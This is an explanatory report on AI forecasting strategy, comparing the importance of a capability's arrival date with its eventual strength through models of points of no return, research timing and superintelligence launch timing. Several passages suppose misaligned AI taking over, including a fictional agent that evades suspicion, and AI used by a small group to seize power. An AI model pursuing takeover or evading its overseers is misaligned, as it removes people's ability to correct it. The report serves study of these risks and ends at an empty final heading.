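# Does It Matter More When an AI Capability Arrives or How Strong It Becomes?

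## The question: when a capability arrives, or how strong it becomes

Strategic forecasters try to predict how artificial intelligence will change the balance of power, wealth and risk, early enough for governments, companies and researchers to act. Some forecasts give dates, such as the year AI will write software as well as an expert programmer. Others concern whether AI will level off near human ability or far exceed it. The two kinds of forecast lead to different plans. People who think the date matters most ask whether a defence, a law or a research programme can be ready in time, while those who think the final strength matters most ask whether any defence would work.

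A *capability* here is something an AI system can do at a stated level of performance, such as finding software flaws as well as a human expert. Its *arrival date* is when some system first reaches that level. Its *eventual strength* is the highest level it ever reaches, however long that takes. Three more terms connect these quantities to action, and a flood can serve as an example to explain them.

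Suppose a town sits on a river with banks four metres high. At midnight, a gauge upstream jumps. The river will overflow its banks at noon and keep rising until the next day. If the river represents an AI capability, its arrival date is noon, when the water reaches four metres, and its eventual strength is the height of the crest. The twelve hours from midnight to noon are the *warning period*, the time between the first clear sign and the moment the water can do harm. The *preparation time* is the eight hours volunteers need to build a sandbag wall one metre high. The *strategic window* is the period in which a preparation can still change the outcome. For the wall, it closes at four in the morning, because work that starts later will not finish by noon.

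The height of the crest matters too. At 3.9 metres the town doesn't need the wall, at 4.5 metres the wall saves it, and at six metres the wall fails. But at three in the morning, residents have to leave whether the crest will be seven metres or nine.

### The point of no return

The sandbag deadline has a counterpart in the debate about AI risk. People worried about AI often reasoned that nobody should choose a career that takes years to produce results, because AI might take over the world first. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted this reasoning but argued that planners need to predict a different deadline. He called it the *point of no return*, the day when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it much. That day could come years before any AI holds political power.

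Kokotajlo gave three scenarios. In the first, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to align it, or make it pursue the goals people want. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The AI takeover itself may take years, but the people worried about it have already lost their chance to prevent it. In the second, weak, narrow AIs spread through the economy, capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and the money at stake creates too much political opposition to any slowdown. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, and politics has become so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

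In two of these three stories, people lose the chance to act while AI is still fairly weak. AI's eventual strength is the reason for the worry, but knowing it would not help anyone predict the deadline. Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to the scenarios, so they show that the gap between deadline and takeover can be long, but not how long it is likely to be. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kokotajlo quotes, had made the same point about catastrophes in general, using climate change as the example. Its effects come so late that the world could pass the point of no return well before the disaster, so the focus should be on the period when people can still act.

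Later in 2020, Kokotajlo used this argument to criticize a popular yardstick, the growth of world economic output. By one common definition, an AI takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it) is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Kokotajlo objected that faster growth and a point of no return would be separate effects of AI capabilities. Each would follow from its own set of capabilities after its own delay, so the two dates would differ unless both the capabilities and the delays matched.

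Growth may well come second. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and firms have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive for most jobs but could still guide a political faction to power. Kokotajlo allowed that growth might come first, and claimed only that economic output is a poor proxy for the date that matters.

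*My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, will take less than three years, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. The percentages are one writer's judgement, but if they are even roughly right, anyone watching output statistics would notice an important capability years after it arrived.

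Kokotajlo's historical illustration is weaker. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output only picked up strongly around 1850. A reader replied that Britain's population growth had already risen from 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 to 0.39% between 1500 and 1700. Someone watching the leading countries rather than the world average would have seen the change sooner. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is the better measure.

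### Whether influence ends on a single date

A critic on LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and AI, objected more sharply to the idea of a point of no return. Commenting on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the critic argued that such a point exists only relative to a particular means of intervening, and gave the example of using a net to stop a falling ball. A one-kilogram ball dropped from rest gains 9.8 units of momentum every second. A net that can stop 49 units works for the first five seconds, and a net twice as strong works for ten. Because the point of no return depends on the net's strength, nobody can use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

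The critic also doubted that influence over something as complicated as AI development ends at any identifiable moment. On this view, people lost a little influence in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem, and a little more when OpenAI launched.

Kokotajlo's original post had already conceded part of this, allowing that control might slip away over several years and that the loss may already have begun. The critic objected that the post treated this gradual loss as an afterthought, when it should be the main picture and any single date a rough approximation of it. Kokotajlo replied that the definition already refers to a "we", a group with some amount of influence today, and that the point comes when most of that remaining influence is gone, so losses before today don't count. Kokotajlo also offered to label the idea a clarifying toy model.

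The critic seems right about the concept, but the practical advice still holds. Every preparation has its own latest starting date, which is the date of the harm minus the preparation time. Suppose a dangerous system is ten years away. Negotiations for a treaty that takes eight years have to begin within two years, while a software fix that takes a month can wait almost the whole decade. In the flooded town, the deadline is four in the morning for the wall and perhaps half past eleven for moving a car. As these deadlines pass, the people involved gradually lose influence, even though each option expires at a fairly definite time.

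Even in a written story, the point of no return has no single agreed date, because it depends on what the characters could still have done. *AI 2027* is a detailed fictional forecast that Kokotajlo later co-wrote. In one of its endings, the people in charge clear a dangerous AI, Agent-4, of suspicion. A reader commenting on *AI Timelines and Points of No Return*, a 2025 essay, placed the point of no return at that decision. The reader added that if nobody had ever caught Agent-4, the point would have come earlier, with choices such as spending too little computing power on safety checks.

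That essay proposes a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still turn AI systems off but no longer have the geopolitical will. Another reader objected that political will is absent now but may appear later, so its loss need not be permanent. The author replied that the term applies only once no independent will to govern remains. This answers the objection but makes the definition hard to apply, because people living through such a moment could hardly distinguish a permanent loss of will from a temporary one.

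*What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023) improves on the single date by describing a distribution of decisions over time, which vary in importance and in how open they are to influence. The decisions that matter might bunch together in one intense period, which some people call crunch time. They might also come in several clumps, dwindle in importance as humans lose power, or lie mostly in the past. The distribution may differ for people in government and people in AI companies. A cluster of important decisions is also of little use if nobody recognises it. People know to change plans if their estimate that crunch time has begun jumps from 5% to 65%, but not if it stays at 48%. In these terms, a strategic window is a period with many decisions that are both important and open to influence.

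### A date is always the date of some level

The argument so far favours timing, but an arrival date depends on which capability is meant. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a magazine conversation, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes one demanding level, "self-sufficient AI". This is AI joined to mines, factories, chip plants and robots so that it can maintain and expand itself with no human labour, even if a plague killed everyone. A forecaster could reasonably expect AI to outperform every software engineer many years earlier, and both dates would be correct answers to the question of when powerful AI arrives.

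Much of the discussion of *timelines*, meaning probability distributions over the date at which AI reaches some very high level, leaves that level vague. Two people may disagree by ten years only because they have different levels in mind. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) asks what timelines now lead up to. They used to lead up to artificial general intelligence, which in Elmore's opinion is basically here.

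A small example shows how date and level are related. Suppose a capability starts at level 1 and doubles every year, reaching 8 in year 3 and 64 in year 6. The capability is breaking into computer systems, and an attacker needs level 8 to succeed. Defenders will finish replacing the vulnerable equipment in year 4, after which attacks no longer work. The ceiling, which is the highest level the capability can ever reach, varies from case to case.

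| Ceiling | Level in year 3 | Level in year 4, when the window closes | Level in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 8 | 16 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 16 | 1,024 |

Raising the ceiling from 100 to 10,000 has no effect on this contest. Growth is identical under both ceilings until well after year 4, so the attacker has a year in which to strike either way. With a ceiling of 5, the attack never works, and the defenders could have kept their old equipment. A delay can also make the attack fail. If the whole process starts two years later, level 8 arrives in year 5, which is too late for the attacker. If the capability doubles every eighteen months instead of every twelve, level 8 arrives at year 4.5, which is also too late.

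In this example, therefore, eventual strength has to exceed the level that decides the outcome. Once it does, any further strength is irrelevant and only timing matters.

The example assumes that growth continues at full speed until it hits the ceiling, but real growth often slows well before that. On the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve with the same underlying growth rate, a ceiling of 100 delays level 8 by only about five weeks. A ceiling of 10, which is still above the level the attacker needs, delays it until early in the sixth year, long after the window has closed. So a ceiling can matter by delaying a capability, even if it never blocks it.

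The window may also shift. A capability that climbs to 10,000 might defeat the new equipment too and open a second contest, with its own required level and deadline. Expectations can also make a window come earlier. A country that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to dominate everyone else, has a reason to act before the rival gets there, so a level of strength that nobody has reached can change what happens now.

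### Three versions of the claim

"Timing matters more than strength" can be a claim about what to forecast, which policy to adopt, or how to divide effort among possible futures. Someone can accept one and reject the others, and different evidence bears on each.

If timing matters more than strength, forecasters should pay more attention to when AI will pass particular levels and less to where it will finally stop. This is good advice when most plausible ceilings are far above the level that decides the outcome, but not when the ceiling might be near or below that level, because forecasters then first need to ask whether the capability will arrive at all. The advice also assumes that they can predict dates with some skill. Even if the date is important, a forecast that could be wrong by ten years in either direction is not much help with a four-year window.

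The policy version can be false even where the forecasting version is true. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI until it is safe to proceed. Elmore thinks the risk has been too high and too close for years, so a slight change in the estimated date doesn't change what to do. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that most timeline updates don't affect a decision if the intervention is strong, and that a plan every small update would upset is probably too fragile to pursue. Elmore grants that some policies depend more on dates than a pause does, and that a careful estimate can be worth making.

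That argument is persuasive for small updates but much less so for large ones. Even someone campaigning for a pause would want to know whether current officials or their successors will make the crucial decisions, because that affects whom to lobby and whether to spend the next year on public protest or on building an organisation. A government can depend less on dates by writing a rule that takes effect when a system reaches a stated level of capability, though it still has to pass the rule before then.

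Kokotajlo's career advice addresses the version of the question about effort. The most likely date isn't always the best one to plan for, because the same effort may do more good if AI arrives at one date than at another. How much good the effort would do, given an arrival date, is called its *leverage*. A researcher who thinks AI will most likely reach a dangerous level in twenty years might sensibly prepare for it to happen in five, if few others are doing so and the work could be ready in time. If the work needs eight years, the researcher should prepare for the later date, even after hearing that the early one has become more likely. Eventual strength matters too, because a capability that can do little damage even at its strongest deserves little effort whenever it arrives.

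## Models of when to do preparatory work

Someone worried about a danger thirty years away can start researching it today, or spend ten years raising money and recruiting so that a larger, better-informed group can do the research later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compared these choices for threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Ord argued that the value of an hour's work depends heavily on when someone does it.

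The main reason to wait is what Ord called *nearsightedness*. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. A researcher who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer may find that AI wasn't the biggest risk, that some other part of AI mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

Four other effects favour starting early. *Course setting* is more useful early because the sooner a group notices that it is heading in the wrong direction, the less effort it wastes. *Self-improvement*, such as taking a degree, brings benefits for longer if it comes first. *Growth* compounds. Ord suggested that an hour of early recruiting could bring a movement a hundred extra hours of work later, though growth slows once the most interested people have joined. *Serial depth* matters because some research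 has stages that must follow one another, like the floors of a skyscraper, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this effect, because the examples from business involved a couple of years at most.

Ord guessed that these effects could be large. Specific research done now might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times as much. Neither figure was based on data. Ord therefore advised spending the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most direct research for later. The exceptions were early research that tests whether a risk is real, or that gives the subject enough academic standing to attract other people.

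That advice depended on when AI would arrive, and Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, then 26 years away. By 2026, Ord's own median estimate for AI that transforms the world was 2038, twelve years away. Money growing at 3% a year more than doubles in 26 years but gains only about 43% in twelve. The threat is also easier to see now, so the same argument supports more direct research than it did in 2014.

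### Preparing for the less likely date

Cotton-Barratt (2015) added in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that nobody knows when the danger will come. If AI arrives late, many people will have had time to work on its safety. If it arrives early, only the people already working can help. Extra work has diminishing returns, so each person working now does more good if AI arrives early.

Cotton-Barratt's model compares AI that arrives "soon", within twenty years, with AI that arrives "later", in the five decades after that. The value of a little extra work is the probability of facing the problem multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. Since the problem's difficulty is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total resources spent. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going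 from 100 to 200, and one extra researcher does ten times as much good in the smaller group. With S for soon and L for later, the comparison is:

value(S) / value(L) = [p(S) / p(L)] × [n(S) / n(L)] × [r(L) / r(S)]

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work people will do on the problem before anyone needs the solution. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, eight for the first ratio and five for each of the others. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Research aimed at early arrival therefore looked about three times as valuable as research aimed at later arrival, although early arrival was estimated to be less than a quarter as likely.

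This calculation assumes that work today attracts no further work. A second model assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially, so anyone who enlarges the total by 1% today leaves it 1% larger from then on. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives. The value of additional work depends instead on how much each problem has already received, because the same effort is a bigger percentage of a smaller total. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on later arrival is about one and a half times as valuable in this model. Cotton-Barratt expected the true value to be between the two models' results.

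The individual estimates varied widely. In the first model, multiplying together the lowest answers to each question gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. These combinations are extreme, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion. The exercise is better evidence that an unlikely early date can deserve serious effort than that it deserves three times as much.

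### Adding up the dates

Both models are cases of a general rule, which is to judge a project by its probability-weighted leverage:

value of project = sum over dates t of P(AI arrives at t) × leverage of the project if AI arrives at t

A slow project can therefore earn its place through the later dates, even if it would be useless at the most likely one.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) turns the rule into a spending plan for a philanthropic fund. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The fund can buy safety research or influence over AI developers, or invest the money to spend later. For each spending schedule, the model multiplies the probability of each possible AGI arrival date by the probability of success given how prepared the world would be, then adds the results. It selects the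 schedule with the highest total. The table gives the approximate share of its capital the fund should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is far away. This is likely because the model assumes that success follows an S-shaped curve, so preparation achieves little until a lot of it has been done. A fund with decades left can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but eight years is too short to save that much.

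Cook and Corlouer also modelled a "fire alarm", when the fund learns for certain that AGI is about to arrive. Six months' notice, with time to spend 10% of the money, improved the result by 36%. A year's notice, with time to spend 20%, improved it by 56%. By comparison, the best spending schedule usually did 5 to 15% better than simply spending the fund's investment returns. All these figures depend on Cook and Corlouer's guesses about returns and difficulty, but they suggest that a reliable warning, and a plan for using it, could help more than optimising the spending schedule.

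*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) used the same model to estimate the value of a better forecast. A funder who went from being nearly certain of a medium-term arrival to being nearly certain of an early one gained 40% by changing plans, while a funder who made the opposite correction gained 20%. Small changes in belief had little effect on the best schedule, which fits Elmore's view of small updates.

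### Forethought's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

A project's leverage also depends on what kind of future it helps to save. In Forethought's note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill tried to estimate this for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development.

If automation happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very probably have achieved it. Progress will then be fast and driven mostly by software, in a world much like the present one. People working on AI safety will have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well. By 2035, governments and firms will have had about a decade of experience with AI at today's level or better, and China may have taken the lead. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to be ahead. If automation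 happens then, the progress that follows will probably be slower still, perhaps slow enough for human-level AI systems to do much of the safety work.

Forethought separates two ways of doing good. *Takeover impact* is the reduction in the risk of AI takeover multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. *Trajectory impact* is the improvement to that future, for example from preventing a coup, multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. On this view, a one-percentage-point cut in takeover risk is worth more if the future without a takeover would go well.

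Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how well the future would go. The forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, gives the scale, where 0 is the future after an AI takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. Each of them estimated the chance of clearing each of four hurdles, given success at the earlier ones, and multiplied the four chances together.

| Hurdle, assuming no AI takeover | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
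|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people never control nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Society reflects well and its members can bargain | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

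Both authors think the future looks best if AI research becomes automated around 2035. They think an earlier date would leave institutions less prepared and make it more likely that a few people seize power, while a later one would give authoritarian governments, particularly China's, a better chance to lead.

Dividing the 2035 value by the 2027 value gives a break-even ratio of 1.29 for Taylor and 1.54 for MacAskill. If a researcher could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case, the 2027 case would offer higher leverage only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's. Dividing the 2035 value by the 2045 value gives 1.93 for Taylor and 1.58 for MacAskill. The 1.93 looks too high, because Taylor's four chances for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14. Using 0.157 would lower the ratio to about 1.75, and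 2035 would still have the highest value of the three dates.

Taylor and MacAskill think that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet the 2027 bar, because skilled people are scarcer than money on that timeline. They advise funders to focus nearer 2035, which leaves time to build organisations that can use large sums. They tentatively favour 2045 for trajectory work. They expect a lower risk of takeover by then, although safety researchers may have less influence over the AI's developers.

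Taylor and MacAskill have little confidence in the numbers. They call the note rough, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 future first. In the table, most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the last two hurdles, values and reflection. Taylor describes the figures for both as guesses whose basis is hard to explain, and MacAskill says he is especially unsure about reflection. If the chances of clearing those two hurdles were the same in 2027 as in 2035, the break-even ratios would fall to 1.04 and 1.06, and the choice of date would hardly affect the value of the future.

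The two authors' values for 2027 differ almost fivefold, but their ratios are fairly close because a low opinion of the future at every date cancels out. This agreement is weak evidence, since the two worked together and shared arguments. The estimates are a good reason to include the value of the future in the calculation, but they can't establish which date has the highest value.

### One allocation, worked through

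Suppose 100 researchers must each prepare for one of the three dates, and they give AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 45% in 2035 and 35% in 2045. Assume Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, equally relevant work at every date and Taylor's published values for the future. Each date's weight is its probability multiplied by the value of the future. The benefit of one more researcher is that weight divided by the total number of researchers preparing for that date. The best split makes this benefit equal for every date that gets any researchers.

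| Arrival | Probability × value = weight | Best split if nobody joins later | People who join later | Best split with later recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% × 0.21 = 0.042 | 20 | 0 | 51 |
| 2035 | 45% × 0.27 = 0.122 | 57 | 100 | 49 |
| 2045 | 35% × 0.14 = 0.049 | 23 | 300 | 0 |

If nobody else joins, the researchers should divide themselves among the dates in proportion to the weights. But if 100 people will join in time for 2035 and 300 in time for 2045, more than half of today's researchers should prepare for 2027, even though it is the least likely date. None should work directly on preparing for 2045, because the 300 newcomers can do that work.

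Someone has to recruit those 300 people, so by Ord's growth argument the zero in the last row applies only to direct research. Some of the best preparation for 2045 may be running courses and founding institutes now.

Replacing Taylor's values with MacAskill's lowers the number preparing for 2027 from 51 to 45. Halving the probability of 2027 to 10% and moving the other 10% to 2035 lowers it to 25. Forecasts of the date therefore matter more here than the disagreement about the value of the future, and assumptions about later recruits matter at least as much.

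### Planning for a wide range of dates

Few people can defend a number as precise as 20%. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argued that people shouldn't choose between short and long timelines. Well-informed experts disagree by decades, and someone with a narrow range has to believe that nearly everyone outside it is wrong. Individual experts' distributions are also wide.

Ord's own distribution is for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. The median is 2038, and the 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Kokotajlo is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, but the distribution Ord quotes from Kokotajlo is also broad. Kokotajlo's most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but with only a 27% chance that it will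 have arrived by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050.

*Broad Timelines* divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term. It gives a 28% chance that this AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. Waiting for certainty wouldn't help either, because Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events themselves, when only crude responses will be possible.

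Kokotajlo's dates have moved earlier since Ord's essay appeared in March. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone, when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made the dates slightly earlier again and specified that they assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who uses them in the leverage rule therefore has to allow separately for the chance that governments slow progress.

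Ord wants governments and civil society to hedge more against early arrival. People who already specialise in AI risk may instead neglect work that takes five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have much effect. Ord gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On Kokotajlo's dates, it would keep less than half, assuming the AI Kokotajlo describes would make the book useless. When someone's best option takes five to ten years, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI.

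Work meant to help many years from now also has to suit a world that will have changed. By 2035, the leading companies may be different, there may be mass unemployment, or China may have a chip industry that export controls helped to create. Ord therefore puts less weight on plans tailored to today's politicians and companies, and is more open to plans that would fail under present conditions.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Ord also posted the essay, agreed that distributions should be broad but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. The commenter gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Planning is also easier for a world that has changed little. Work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at late arrival tends to help less if AI comes early.

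The worked example assumed that preparation for one date is useless for any other. If each person preparing for 2027 also counts as a quarter of a researcher preparing for 2035, the best number to assign to 2027 rises from 51 to about 69. If each counts as half, all 100 should prepare for 2027. So people with identical forecasts may want very different plans because they disagree about how much work carries over.

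How much preparatory work carries over probably varies by field. A method for testing AI models might remain useful for several generations of them, but a campaign built around a particular president won't be useful after the term ends. Preparing for early arrival can also do harm if AI comes late. Another reader worried that AI companies use the expectation of early arrival to justify pushing the technology forward. Ord worried that people who warn of imminent change may lose credibility if years pass without it.

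### Problems that later AI could solve

The other reason to postpone work is that AI itself might do it better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a period when AI speeds up research so much that a century of technological progress happens in a few years. A sceptic might say that the only preparation worth doing is making sure superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, has the right goals, because an AI with the wrong goals would take over and nothing else would matter, while one with the right goals could solve the remaining problems.

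MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that work on some problems can wait for more capable AI. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today would only bring them forward by a few years. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later. Their test for waiting is whether capable AI will be available before the problem arrives and before the last good chance to deal with it.

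Some problems can't be left for superintelligence to solve because they arrive too early. For example, a small group might use AI of intermediate strength to seize control of a country. The same group would then control superintelligence once it existed, and nobody else would be able to ask it to restore the balance of power.

Other problems arrive late but have to be dealt with early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives three reasons why the opportunity to deal with such a problem might end before the problem arrives.

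- **Precedents.** Governments are already setting rules on autonomous weapons, and the authors expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement stayed in force, effectively unchanged, for nearly 60 years.
- **Time lags.** Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence may not shorten that much. Political leaders and chief executives also stay in office for years, so choices made now affect who will be in charge.
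- **Ignorance about who will win.** The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of having all of them. They could agree now to share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to.

The third argument is the weakest because a promise to share helps only if the winner can't break it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such commitments credible would be very challenging. The argument from time lags is stronger because it depends only on ordinary facts about how long people take to negotiate, learn and leave office.

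The test is easier to apply than the leverage rule, which needs a probability for every date, because it requires knowing only the order of events. If countries sign a space treaty in 2027, superintelligence would arrive too late to advise the drafters whether it came in 2032 or 2045.

### How strong the models expect AI to become

All these models are about when AI will become dangerous or transformative, and they mostly assume that it will. Cotton-Barratt left out the possibility that human-level AI doesn't arrive within seventy years, because current work would probably matter less in that case. Ord's 2026 distribution is for the arrival of AI strong enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong.

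In the worked example, this omission affects how the researchers divide among the three dates only if doubt about AI's eventual strength varies by date. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI levels off before it can threaten anyone. If that chance is the same for all three dates, every weight halves and the researchers divide exactly as before, with 51 preparing for 2027, though they have half as much reason to work on AI rather than on something else. If only AI that arrives in 2027 might level off, only the 2027 weight halves, and the number preparing for that date falls to 29.

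Forethought expects that if further improvements prove difficult, AI will arrive later and advance more slowly afterwards. MacAskill accordingly puts the chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage at 90% if AI research becomes automated in 2027, 75% in 2035 and 60% in 2045. In those estimates, a later date is partly a proxy for a weaker lead, so a planner who changes the assumed date also has to reconsider the assumed strength.

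## Models of when to deploy advanced AI

Ord, Cotton-Barratt and the others treated AI's arrival date as outside the control of the people preparing for it. But developers and governments have some control over the date, because they can launch a dangerous system as soon as it works or hold it back while researchers make it safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) worked out how long they should wait if only the length and quality of the lives of people alive today matter.

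Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with heart disease. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, so people could also die because of a delay.

### Whether to launch at all

Bostrom's first model offers one choice, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

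(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and this is true for any x below about 97%.

This threshold depends heavily on how strong AI eventually becomes, which the model represents as the length and quality of life after a successful launch. The table shows the highest risk at which launching is still worthwhile.

| Quality of life after launch | If people then live 60 more years | If people then live 1,400 more years |
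|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 33.3% | 97.1% |
| Twice as good | 66.7% | 98.6% |
| Ten times as good | 93.3% | 99.7% |

If AI levelled off before it could lengthen or improve anyone's life, no risk would be worth taking.

### How long to wait

The second model lets people choose the launch date. Safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, while ordinary deaths continue until the launch. If the risk today is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. If it falls by 50% a year, the best wait is 3.9 years. If it falls by only 1% a year, people should launch at once, because too many of them would die before the research made much difference. The best wait is longest when the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow but not useless.

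Bostrom then varied how good life would be after a successful launch. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and benefits discounted by 3% for each year of delay, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives best waits of 11.3 years if life afterwards is no better than now, 6.7 years if it is twice as good and 4.1 years if it is ten times as good. Under Bostrom's formula, the best wait would still be about 3.6 years even if life after launch were infinitely good. Improvements beyond tenfold therefore shorten the wait by at most about six months, compared with about seven years for the first tenfold improvement.

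### Why the effect of strength levels off

A simplified version of the model shows where this result comes from. The formula is in Bostrom's appendix, but the numbers are this report's own examples.

Let m be the yearly risk of death before launch. The risk of catastrophe at launch starts at p0 and falls over time as p0·exp(−λt), where λ is the rate of safety progress. A year of life before launch is worth 1, a successful launch is worth V, and a failed one is worth nothing. The expected value of launching at time t is

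E(t) = (1 − exp(−mt))/m + exp(−mt) × (1 − p0·exp(−λt)) × V

The first term is the ordinary life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the value of success.

Now suppose the risk has fallen to p, and consider waiting a little longer. Per year of waiting, a person gains one year of ordinary life and λpV from the improved odds. The same person loses m(1 − p)V from the chance of dying before the launch. The best moment is when gains and losses are equal:

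1 + λpV = m(1 − p)V

Dividing by V and solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m − 1/V)/(m + λ)

The wait is the time the risk takes to fall from p0 to p*, which is ln(p0/p*)/λ. The table uses m = 0.025 (40 years of remaining life), λ = 0.25 (the risk falls by about 22% a year) and p0 = 0.5.

| Value of success, V | Risk at which to launch, p* | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or less | none | never launch |
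| 45 | 1.0% | 15.6 years |
| 60 | 3.0% | 11.2 years |
| 100 | 5.5% | 8.9 years |
| 1,400 | 8.8% | 6.9 years |
| Unlimited | 9.1% | 6.8 years |

V appears in the formula only as 1/V, the value of a year of ordinary life relative to the prize. This term is close to zero when the prize is large. A bigger prize increases the loss from a failed launch and the loss from dying before the launch in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. Raising V from 1,400 to infinity moves the launch by about six weeks, whereas raising the initial risk from 50% to 80% moves it by nearly two years.

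Strength still matters near the bottom of the table. At V = 60, launching immediately is worth 30, never launching is worth 40, and waiting 11.2 years before launching is worth about 54. So someone who rejects an immediate launch may still have good reason to plan a later one.

The levelling-off depends on the risk staying fixed as the prize grows. A stronger AI may be harder to control, which would raise p0 or lower λ and so change the best date. The model also treats death as the worst outcome. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that AI might leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it. If failure is as bad as success is good, the wait for a very large prize rises from 6.8 to 9.6 years. The wait still levels off, unless greater strength worsens failure faster than it improves success.

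### Moving quickly, then pausing

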